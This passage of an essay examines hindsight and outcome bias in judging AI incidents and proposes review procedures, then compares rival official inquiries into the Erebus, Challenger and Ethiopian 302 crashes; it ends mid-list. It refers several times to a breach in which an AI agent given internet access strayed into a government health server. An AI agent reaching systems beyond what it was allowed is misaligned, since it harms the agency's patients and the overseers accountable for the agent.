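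But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. All their comparisons combined gave a *d* of 0.12. The published margin of error, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12 and may contain a misprint, so it is unclear whether they can rule out zero. Even the top of that range is well below 0.60, and chance alone probably does not explain the gap. An online atlas of replications lists another failure to replicate Fischhoff (1975), by Pinto in 2024.

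Two meta-analyses cover many more studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on the task, and that in some conditions it would change no one's. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39.

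The evidence supports an average hindsight bias of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. The effect is probably smaller for AI incidents, because Guilbault and colleagues found less bias about real events than about trivia questions, and less about good or bad outcomes than about neutral ones. Only 12 of the 95 studies they reviewed were unpublished, so they may also have missed some that found no bias. Hindsight bias is real, but too small to explain every claim that a company "should have known".

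### How hindsight produces opposite lessons

A critic who reads about an incident tends to find the warnings obvious. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the American failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The critic concludes that the company was careless and that someone should make it take warnings seriously.

A defender may remember taking the risk more seriously than they did. Someone at the company who gave a breach a 2% chance in May might remember in August having said 10%. They would then conclude that the company had weighed a serious risk and accepted it for good reasons, so its way of assessing risks does not need to change. The written estimate from May would correct that memory, and would also show the critic that at least one person had not found the danger obvious.

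Other defenders say nobody could have foreseen the incident. Roese and Vohs found conflicting results on whether bad outcomes increase or reduce hindsight bias, and suggest that the effect depends on how much control people had over the outcome. People with control protect themselves by calling the outcome unforeseeable, while bystanders feel clever by saying they knew it would happen. This would explain much of what executives and commentators say after an AI incident, though few of the studies behind it were about accidents.

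Even among bystanders, hindsight bias can depend on which side someone is on. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. PsyPost's *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden's win* describes a similar result from the 2020 US election. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024), who ran that study, mention a proposal that seeing a bad outcome as inevitable helps people cope with disappointment. If so, critics who had hoped an AI system would fail might show less of the bias than enthusiasts who had hoped it would work, but nobody appears to have tested this.

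### When an outcome really does teach something

People should learn from outcomes, so a higher estimate after an incident is not always a bias. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball at a time and puts each back. The first four draws give two red and two blue, so the chance of blue on the fifth seems to be 50%. The fifth ball is blue.

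If every mixture seemed equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of blue is:

**(blue balls so far + 1) ÷ (all balls so far + 2)**

This gives 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, before the fifth draw and 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, after it. The urn probably holds more blue balls than anyone had reason to think, so the real chance of blue on the fifth draw was probably above 50% too. But a person who said 50% at the time made no mistake.

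An AI breach can likewise show that people had underrated a risk, and everyone should then use the higher estimate for the next system. That does not mean they should have used it before the breach. Roese and Vohs say that hindsight is useful for current and future decisions but misleading for judging past ones. If a patient's later X-ray shows a tumour, a doctor should treat it, but should not expect a colleague to have seen it in an earlier X-ray that looked normal.

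Hindsight bias can accompany real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who learned some facts misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth, but also made better estimates about things they had not yet seen. So people who exaggerate what they knew before a breach may still be better at judging the next one.

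Courts have mistaken what seems obvious in hindsight for what could have been foreseen. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes a 1931 case in which an American court punished the executors of a will for not selling the dead man's shares before the crash of 1929. The court called it "common knowledge" that a crash was almost sure to come. If that had been common knowledge, few people would have paid pre-crash prices for shares.

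### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it mostly fails. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, by whatever method.

One possible exception is a study of 132 people by Conklin, who thought that warnings failed because people got them too late. He gave some of them a warning before any facts of the case. Those who got it put the likelihood of the injury they read about at 41.9% on average, and the others put it at 56.0%. But no group judged the cases without knowing about the injury. The warning also told people that they tend to overestimate, so it may have made them lower their answers too far.

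Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked people to rate a convicted murderer's risk of reoffending at the time of his release. Psychology students rated the risk higher if they knew he had later committed a violent offence, unless they were explicitly told to disregard this because nobody could have known it. A similar instruction barely helped Fischhoff's students, and this study had only 16 to 19 students in each condition. Forensic professionals showed no significant bias, but their groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate one.

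Explaining how other outcomes could have occurred has better support. It is a form of considering the opposite, the check that reduced bias in the death penalty experiment. In one study, doctors who had to give a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may decide that the real outcome was inevitable.

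The method does not always work. Roese and Vohs count a 1997 study of judges among its successes, but Conklin reports that it made no difference in that study. It can also backfire if the alternative comes with a satisfying cause, because neat explanations make the past look more predictable. "The breach might not have happened" leaves the outcome uncertain, but "if only OpenAI had acted on the alert, the breach would not have happened" gives a neat explanation for it.

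In his review, Fischhoff favours reconstructing what people knew at the time as a remedy, though he says only that this "might help". An experiment by Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gives some reason for optimism. Students who knew how a scenario had turned out first gave that outcome an average chance of 59%, although they had been told to ignore it. When they reread the scenario with the outcome left out, their average fell to 49%, almost the same as that of students who never knew the outcome. Two weeks later it was 54%, compared with 63% for scenarios they had last judged with the outcome included.

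The 90 students had already read about hindsight bias and may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. Still, leaving the outcome out of the first pages of an incident report does no harm.

Writing forecasts down beforehand may not make people more surprised by the outcome. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, asked 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that the answers were unrelated to whether the scientists had registered their predictions in advance. The scientists chose whether to register, so this is weak evidence about the effect of registering.

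### A procedure for AI incidents

No published study seems to have tested a full procedure for AI incidents, but the evidence suggests the following one:

1. Decide whose foresight is in question and when they could last have acted. For the Medicare breach, this could be the team that gave the agent internet access, and the date must be no later than 18 June.
2. Collect documents dated before then. Useful ones include system cards (the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and known risks), test results, bug reports and forecasts. Choose them by a rule such as "every alert from this tool since January", because someone who looks for the relevant ones is already using hindsight.
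3. Count the similar warnings that came to nothing, as well as the one that came true. Keep a separate count of those that someone acted on, since nothing may have happened *because* they acted.
4. Give the documents to people who do not know the outcome. Ask them to divide 100% among several possible outcomes, including that nothing goes wrong.

The last step is the most valuable because everyone who normally reviews a forecast already knows what happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence points out that this includes the analyst who made the forecast, the official who used it and the overseer who evaluates it.

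It is also the hardest step. Most people who could judge an AI system's risks have heard of the Hugging Face breach, so the organisers would have to disguise the company and change some details. Raters may also guess that something went wrong simply because they are being asked. Conklin makes this objection to splitting a trial so that jurors judge a defendant's conduct before they hear about the injury. The organisers could address this problem by mixing in files from projects that had no incident.

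When an incident can't be disguised, reviewers can at least measure hindsight bias. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process*, gave groups of doctors one real case with three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. If reviewers of an AI incident criticised the same decisions much more harshly when the ending was bad, the organisers would know not to take the criticism at face value.

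An empty file may mean only that nobody ran the tests, so reviewers should not clear a company on that basis alone. They should also ask what the company could have found out at a reasonable cost before the date in step 1.

### One warning in 200

Suppose a company has run an AI agent 20,000 times. Its monitoring tool raised similar alerts in 200 of those runs. The company acted on none of them, and the last one preceded a breach. One breach also came without any alert. These numbers are invented:

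| | Runs | Runs that ended in a breach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an alert | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Without an alert | 19,800 | 1 | 0.005% |

A critic can correctly say that an alert made a breach about a hundred times more likely, while a defender can correctly say that 199 of the 200 alerts were not followed by a breach. A reader who hears about only one alert and one breach cannot tell how either person arrived at their figure.

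The 0.5% is partly hindsight, because when the last alert came in, the team had seen 199 alerts, none followed by a breach. Using the urn formula, a sensible estimate at that moment was 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. After the breach, the estimate is 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%, which the company should use for the next alert. A critic who says the team should have seen a 30% risk needs evidence besides the breach.

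Fischhoff's students also roughly doubled the odds they gave an outcome, on average, when told it had happened. The size of a change therefore doesn't show whether it is learning or bias. It is learning if the person applies the new estimate to the next alert, and bias if they apply it to what the team should have thought about the last one.

Much of the argument will be about which alerts count as similar. The critic might include only alerts about agents reaching outside networks, and find that one in four preceded a breach. The defender might include every alert the tool raised, and find that one in 2,000 did. Someone who does not know which alert preceded the breach should therefore decide which alerts are similar.

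The count is also a fair estimate of the risk only if the 200 alerts looked alike, and the last one may have looked worse. Raters could check this by reading all 200 without knowing the outcome. If they estimate a 30% risk for the last alert and close to zero for the others, the critic was right that it stood out. If they cannot tell it from the rest, the team could have foreseen a risk of about 0.5%, and whether that was enough to stop the run depends on what the team would have lost by stopping.

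## Judging a decision apart from its result

Suppose the raters conclude that the team could have foreseen a 0.5% risk of a breach when the last alert came in. People can still disagree about whether letting the agent continue was a bad decision, and they all now know how it ended. Outcome bias is rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly. Unlike hindsight bias, it can occur even when everyone agrees on how large the risk was.

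### The heart operation

Baron and Hershey reported the classic experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

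Without the operation, the man can expect to live about 10 more years, in pain. With it, he has an 8% chance of dying from it and a 92% chance of living about 15 years without pain, which averages 13.8 years if the 15-year life expectancy applies to survivors. A cautious person might still refuse, and Baron and Hershey chose 8% because it made the decision look difficult. But whether the man lived doesn't affect whether the risk was worth taking. The students nevertheless rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

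Each student rated both versions, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. This probably made the effect look smaller. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked eight students whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but on average those seven had taken it into account anyway.

Further experiments dealt with other explanations:

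- **The physician may have known more than the students did.** The researchers therefore switched to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and said that the gambler had no extra information. One man gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.
- **A death may suggest a clumsy surgeon.** In another experiment the physician only gave advice and hospital staff operated. Students still expected the physician to be more competent in future if the patient had done well.
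- **The students may have had nothing else to go on.** In the last experiment, they read about a classmate who drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards and then from an ordinary one. Red cards won money. Switching decks makes more sense after a loss than after a win, so the classmate who lost had made the better decision. But 12 of the 29 students who read about losses became less willing to let the classmate choose for them, compared with one of the 29 who read about wins.

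In the roulette experiment, students also rated a man who played safe and kept the sure $200. They gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An AI company that delays a release may likewise look wise or timid depending on how a rival's release turns out.

### A larger replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each participant read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The effect sizes (*d*) were 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, two to three times the average size of hindsight bias.

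The effect may be smaller in ordinary life. The replication used a single scenario. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded, which drew their attention to the result. No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

People who said outcomes should not count also showed the bias, with a *d* of 0.64. Only 44 participants said this, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. I find it more interesting that so few people said this than that they showed the bias, because most of Baron and Hershey's students had said outcomes should not count.

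The other 94% of participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count, or at least did not deny it. They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. But many people who condemn a company after a bad result may be applying a principle they hold, and if so, pointing out the bias will not change their minds.

The bias also appeared in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people. Respondents rated the physician's decision 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The published wording lists two death rates for the operation, 8% and 2%, in the same order as success and death, so people who read that the patient died may also have read that the operation was safer. If so, they gave the better decision a lower rating.

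### Decisions that were only lucky

Outcome bias also protects people who took a bad risk and got away with it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The decisions were the same in each case, but participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. They also thought the manager more deserving of promotion after a near miss than after a failure (*Management Insights*, 2008).

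NASA had made a similar mistake with a real risk. Foam debris regularly struck space shuttles during launch, and Dillon and Tinsley think each safe return made engineers and managers less worried about it. In 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia and its crew.

In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but had not necessarily changed how likely they thought failure was. A manager can therefore state the correct risk and still act as if the danger had passed.

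Organisations can learn from near misses as well as from accidents. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes research by Peter Madsen and others on airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses in a recognised category if that category was already known to have caused accidents. Madsen also studied NASA, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that staff there catalogued near misses better when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The airlines' success may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of AI incident. A driverless car that nearly hits someone fits a familiar category, but an agent that strays into a government server probably did not in June 2026.

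### Why the same near miss reassures and alarms

The risk consultant Peter Sandman, in *Interpreting Near Misses*, suggests that safety professionals and everyone else learn different things from a near miss. His argument is easier to follow as a formula:

**accidents per year = close calls per year × share of close calls that end in an accident**

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 100 close calls with pedestrians in a year and no collisions. A safety engineer who believes that one close call in 50 ends in a collision would have expected two collisions, so the engineer thinks the company was lucky and wants fewer close calls. Someone with no idea how often close calls end in collisions can reasonably take the same record as evidence that they rarely do, and feel reassured.

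Both are reasoning sensibly, and the numbers are not enough to tell which of them is right. If the engineer is right about the share, a year like this has about a 13% chance of happening (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times), which is unlikely but far from impossible. Records of how many close calls other fleets had for each collision would help both of them.

The description of a near miss matters too. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss "resilient" if people see it as a disaster they avoided and "vulnerable" if they see it as one that almost happened. In scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the resilient reading led to riskier choices and the vulnerable reading counteracted this. Sandman's summary of the research is less encouraging. He says people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions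 as people who hear about none, so an alarming description may only cancel the false reassurance.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people, that measures this tendency and helps predict how someone will respond to a near miss. This tendency may be another reason people interpret the Medicare breach differently.

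### When a result is good evidence

The main objection to ignoring results is that outsiders rarely know what risk a decision-maker took. Baron and Hershey's participants knew the operation's death rate, but the public usually does not know what an AI company's tests showed before a release, and the company may have reasons to hide it. Baron and Hershey accept this objection and say that if the result is all anyone knows, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a bad one came from a bad decision.

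How much a result shows depends on how often careful and careless decisions lead to it. Suppose that careful releases of an AI model cause harm 2% of the time and careless ones 10%:

| What happens | After a careful release | After a careless release | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2% | 10% | 5 to 1 in favour of "careless" |
| No harm | 98% | 90% | about 1.09 to 1 in favour of "careful" |

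Someone who starts out thinking the company is equally likely to have been careful or careless should be 83% sure it was careless after a harmful release, but only 52% sure it was careful after a harmless one. It would take 19 harmless releases to outweigh one harmful release, assuming the company was equally careful each time and the results were independent.

An uneventful launch is therefore a poor reason to praise a laboratory. It is an even weaker reason in the first month, because some harms take time to surface. The Medicare breach took more than three months to become public. If only half of harms are visible after a month, the probabilities of seeing no harm are 99% and 95%, and the ratio falls to 1.04 to 1. Better reasons for praise would be that the laboratory tested for the right dangers, or delayed the launch when a test went badly.

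Critics can also give a harmful result too much weight. If nine companies in ten are careful, one harmful release raises the chance that the company behind it was careless from 10% to only 36%, so it is still more likely that a careful company had bad luck. The critic and the defender would learn more by reading the test results than by arguing about the harm.

Once people judging the decision know the risk the company faced, the result is no further evidence for or against it. If they know only the company's own estimate of the risk, the result is evidence about whether that estimate was too low, but it isn't enough to show whether the company was unreasonable to believe it.

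### Blame, compensation and safety lessons

Results may properly matter for other purposes, such as assigning blame. If two equally drunk drivers set off and one gets home safely while the other hits a child who runs into the road, most people blame the second driver more, although only luck separates the two. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1976. Some accept that the second driver is more blameworthy. Others think the two are equally blameworthy and that people are simply angrier with the one who hurt someone.

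Civil liability, the law on who must pay for harm, does not depend on philosophers agreeing. If a careless driver injures a child, someone must pay the medical bills, but there is nobody to compensate if the driver hits nobody. Making companies pay according to results can also encourage care beforehand. If a company must pay $100 million for every harm it causes, a careful release in the example above costs it $2 million on average and a careless one $10 million. The incentive weakens if a disaster would cost more than the company owns.

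Baron and Hershey also defend punishing people more when the consequences are worse. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. That argument is weaker when investigators have documents showing what the person knew.

A safety lesson is different because it is for people who have not yet made a decision and cannot know how it will turn out. In the example, nine careless releases in ten cause no harm. The companies behind those nine need to make the same changes as the company behind the tenth.

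### Luck in AI judgements

Few studies have tested outcome bias in how people judge AI systems or their operators. In the hospital experiment by Lima and colleagues, a patient's death increased blame for everyone involved, but blame is different from a rating of the decision. Recent work on liability is mostly about other questions. For example, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American evidence that jurors are more likely to hold a physician liable if the physician rejects an AI system's advice.

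When several AI agents are involved, people may not know which decision to judge. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played a game alongside AI agents and saw the result only after a series of decisions. They often failed to identify which decisions had led to a poor result.

The most direct recent test, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), examines AI agents that write lessons after a task and read them before the next one. Eleven models were given a choice between two tools, one of which had clearly worked more often in the past. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had chosen the better tool, but it failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with access to both the lesson and the full record.

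Models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the chance failure, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because half the records did not rule out that the better tool had developed a fault. The lesson raised that rate by about 4 percentage points when the record said that failures were independent, and by about 18 when it did not. Six models clearly let the chance failure influence their later choices, while any effect on the other five, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, was below 10 points.

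Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand reduced the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. The second remedy changed two things at once, so it is unclear which helped. Neither remedy brought every model up to the standard set in advance. Still, human investigators could easily adopt the option of recommending no change. Investigators who have to recommend something will do so even after plain bad luck.

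### Rating the decision first

Baron and Hershey suggest going back over a bad result from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. For an AI incident, reviewers could start from the procedure for judging foresight, in which raters who do not know the outcome estimate the risk from earlier documents, and add four steps:

1. Record the options, including waiting, and what each would have cost.
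2. Record the decision-makers' own estimate of the risk, if they made one.
3. Ask the raters to rate the decision, for example from −3 to 3, and write down their reasons.
4. Reveal the result. Raters may change their rating only if they can name something the result taught them about what the decision-makers knew or did.

Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers recommended publishing a scientific manuscript more often when it reported positive results, although the rest was identical. Some journals now avoid this by judging a study's methods before the results exist. AI companies could similarly record their options, what they know and how risky they think a release is before it happens, when nobody can yet adjust the record to fit the outcome.

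Reviewers should also apply the procedure to some uneventful releases. Inquiries normally follow failures, so a company that takes bad risks and gets lucky may never have to explain those risks. Reviewing a random sample would limit the work.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach would be a good test case. By 12 August the company could have written to Services Australia with partial facts, or waited until it knew more. Writing early risked a false alarm and some embarrassment, while waiting left the agency unaware of a weakness that someone else might find. Raters could judge that choice without learning whether anyone else found it. Whether they thought the delay reasonable or reckless, they would have to stand by their rating regardless of whether it later emerged that a criminal had used the same weakness to steal patient files.

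## Comparing rival official inquiries into aviation and space accidents

Official accident investigators have wreckage, recordings, witnesses and often years to think, but they can still disagree. In each of the three accidents described in full here, at least two competent bodies examined much the same evidence and reached different findings. Some of those disagreements were about facts, and better evidence settled them. Others were about which of the true causes deserved the most attention.

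### The international rules

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. Other countries involved, such as the one where the aircraft was designed, can send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer.

The sole aim of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents. The foreword to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) states that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". This rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because most readers will take a phrase like "the captain's decision" as blame despite the foreword.

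Annex 13 also includes a procedure for handling disagreement, which the BEA, the French accident agency, explains in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. The country leading the investigation sends a draft report to the other participating countries. If a country comments within 60 days, the lead country must either include the substance of the comments in the report or, if it disagrees, append them if the commenting country wants. Readers should then be able to see both views in one document.

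### Air New Zealand flight 901

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing trip over Antarctica flew into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board.

Both official inquiries accepted that the aircraft was working properly and was exactly on its programmed course. The crew had entered the route the airline gave them, but someone at the airline had changed the coordinates of its last point, and nobody had told the crew. According to Lawlink (2020), the change was made about six hours before departure and moved the point about 27 miles. The old route ran down the flat ice of McMurdo Sound, and the new one ran straight at the mountain. The captain had descended well below the airline's official minimum of 16,000 feet, and the light had produced a whiteout, in which a snow slope is invisible even in clear air.

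Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, reported first, in mid-1980. He gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area of poor visibility when the crew was unsure of its position. According to NZHistory, a government history site, he later explained that by "probable cause" he meant "the last thing that made the accident inevitable". He also listed failures by the airline and the regulator, including the change of route and a misleading briefing. In a passage reproduced on Erebus.co.nz, he added that air traffic controllers at McMurdo had not had a chance to study the airline's altitude limits.

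The government announced a royal commission in March, before he finished, according to Erebus.co.nz's *Hon. Justice Peter Mahon*. Mahon, a High Court judge, was its only member. The New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981) lists his ten terms of reference. He had to determine whether anyone had contributed to the crash by an act or omission in a job they "had a duty to perform", a question much closer to blame than Annex 13 allows. He also had to determine whether the law on investigating air accidents was adequate.

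Mahon named ten factors and thought the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. He cleared the pilots, and NZHistory quotes him as saying that the "single dominant and effective cause" was the mistake of the officials who programmed the aircraft to fly at Erebus and did not tell the crew.

Chippindale and Mahon each listed several necessary causes and then singled out one as the main cause. Chippindale chose the last one, so he could hardly have picked a mistake made in an office before the flight. Mahon chose the one that, in words quoted by Papers Past's *DC10 crash blamed on omissions by airline*, "continued to operate" from take-off until impact, which all but ruled out a decision made near the end of the flight. Part of their famous conflict was therefore a difference in stopping rules.

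The rest was about facts. Erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report* compares the two reports point by point:

| Question | Chief inspector | Royal commission |
|---|---|---|
| Did the changed route mislead the crew? | He found no evidence that it had. | It did. They had prepared for a flight down McMurdo Sound. |
| Was 16,000 feet a firm limit? | Yes. | Only on paper. Most earlier flights had gone lower, and the airline advertised the low-level views. |
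| What did the whiteout look like? | An area of limited visibility. | An illusion that hid the slope from pilots who thought they could see well. |
| Was the crew alarmed? | The two flight engineers were, increasingly. | Mahon took a very different view of the cockpit recording. |

The site belongs to the New Zealand pilots' association and openly favours Mahon, but it gives paragraph numbers, so a sceptical reader can check.

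Mahon's answer to the first question was better supported, because he had evidence that Chippindale lacked. *Erebus site launched* (2010), a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes what appears to be a later judgment by the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court. According to the passage, the most important reason for rejecting the finding of pilot error was testimony from the captain's widow and daughters, who had seen him plotting the route on maps at home the night before the flight. Plotting it would have shown him a track over the Sound. If so, the crew were confident of a mistaken position, rather than uncertain of their position as Chippindale thought.

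Mahon also had more ways to test what people told him. Lawyers cross-examined witnesses during his 75 days of hearings, and he interviewed 15 people overseas and visited the crash site. Chippindale had relied on airline representatives at the site to tell him which papers were relevant.

The second question is harder to settle because people disagree about what to expect of pilots, and no further evidence about the flight would resolve that. Someone can accept that the airline tolerated low flying and still think a captain should keep to the written minimum until radar controllers have identified the aircraft.

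Mahon then asked why nobody had told the crew. He found that the airline's flight operations division gave its instructions verbally, including the order to change the coordinates, and kept almost no records. The chief executive told Mahon that he ran the whole airline that way. Mahon did not blame the board, because he thought no board member could be expected to check daily flight operations. Another investigator might have held the board responsible too.

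In paragraph 377 of his report on the Erebus crash, Justice Peter Mahon accused airline witnesses of a planned deception, "an orchestrated litany of lies". He also ordered the airline to pay $150,000 towards the inquiry. The Court of Appeal quashed that order in December 1981. Woodhouse, Cooke and their colleagues held in *Judgments of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand* that the accusation was outside Mahon's powers and that he had not given the accused a fair chance to answer it. The Privy Council dismissed his appeal in 1983. According to Lawlink, it rejected the idea of a conspiracy but still thought the airline had blundered inexcusably.

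The courts did not overturn Mahon's account of the crash, though people sometimes say they did. According to NZHistory's *Court action following Erebus disaster inquiry*, the Court of Appeal said the case was not about the cause of the crash, and the passage on the pilots' forum says his report "convincingly clears" the two pilots of negligence. Yet no minister tabled his report in Parliament until 1999. Until then, according to Scoop, the chief inspector's report was the only official account, so official status was a poor guide to which report had the better evidence.

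### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, and gave it 120 days to find the probable cause and recommend corrective action. The House of Representatives' science committee, which oversees NASA, then reviewed the commission's work, held its own hearings and reported in October.

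The two bodies agreed on the physical cause. Rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. The joint's design was faulty, and the cold that morning made the problem worse. They also agreed that O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, and that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the evening before against launching in such cold. Under pressure from NASA officials, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

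The Rogers Commission and the House committee disagreed about why NASA launched Challenger despite the engineers' objection. The Rogers Commission called the decision flawed because the senior managers who made it did not know about the objection or the recent history of the booster joint. It thought they would very probably have waited if they had known. The House committee said the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top NASA and contractor staff. It noted that the joint's problems were common knowledge at every level of shuttle management and that NASA headquarters had been briefed on them in detail in August 1985.

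If managers never heard the warnings, NASA needed better ways of passing them up. But if they heard the warnings and did not grasp how serious they were, a better channel would not have helped.

Both accounts can be right, because they cover different periods. The August briefing is good evidence for the House committee's view of the preceding years. But the committee's theory does not explain why, on the last night, the most senior managers did not hear about the engineers' objection.

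The Rogers Commission also supplied some of the best evidence for its rival's conclusion. In the discussion before launch, people had looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings. Some of those were warm and some cold, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission added the flights without damage and found that all four launches with a joint temperature below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, so the problem in this part of the decision was analysis rather than communication.

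The Rogers Commission and the House committee also disagreed less about the Challenger accident than people usually think. The commission titled one chapter "An Accident Rooted in History" and described how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. The House committee somewhat exaggerated the difference by treating the commission's conclusion as mainly about communication and procedures.

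### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. The plane was a Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. Another 737 MAX, flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had crashed less than five months earlier after MCAS acted on a false reading.

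The flight recorders settle most of the sequence:

1. Just after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's controls, and it corrupted his airspeed display.
2. The captain tried to engage the autopilot and succeeded on the third attempt. It disconnected after about half a minute. The engines stayed at take-off power.
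3. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain corrected it electrically for two seconds, and five seconds later MCAS pushed again. His next correction lasted nine seconds.
4. The crew switched off the electric controls for the stabilizer, which stopped MCAS. They then could not move the stabilizer with the hand wheel.
5. About two and a half minutes later, the electric controls were working again. MCAS pushed the nose down a last time, and the aircraft dived.

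Three agencies took part. The Ethiopian bureau led, through a committee that the transport minister set up by decree. The country's aviation regulator and the airline were its technical advisers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) represented the United States, where Boeing designed and built the aircraft, and Boeing advised the NTSB. The BEA took part because it had read the recorders. The Ethiopian bureau was responsible for finding the causes and writing the report, while the other two could only contribute and comment.

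The bureau concluded that the most probable cause was MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down because of the false reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the bureau's list of contributing factors, all of which concern the aircraft or Boeing. They include reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction, and training that did not mention MCAS.

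The BEA agreed about MCAS. It wanted the bureau to add that:

- the crew had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed;
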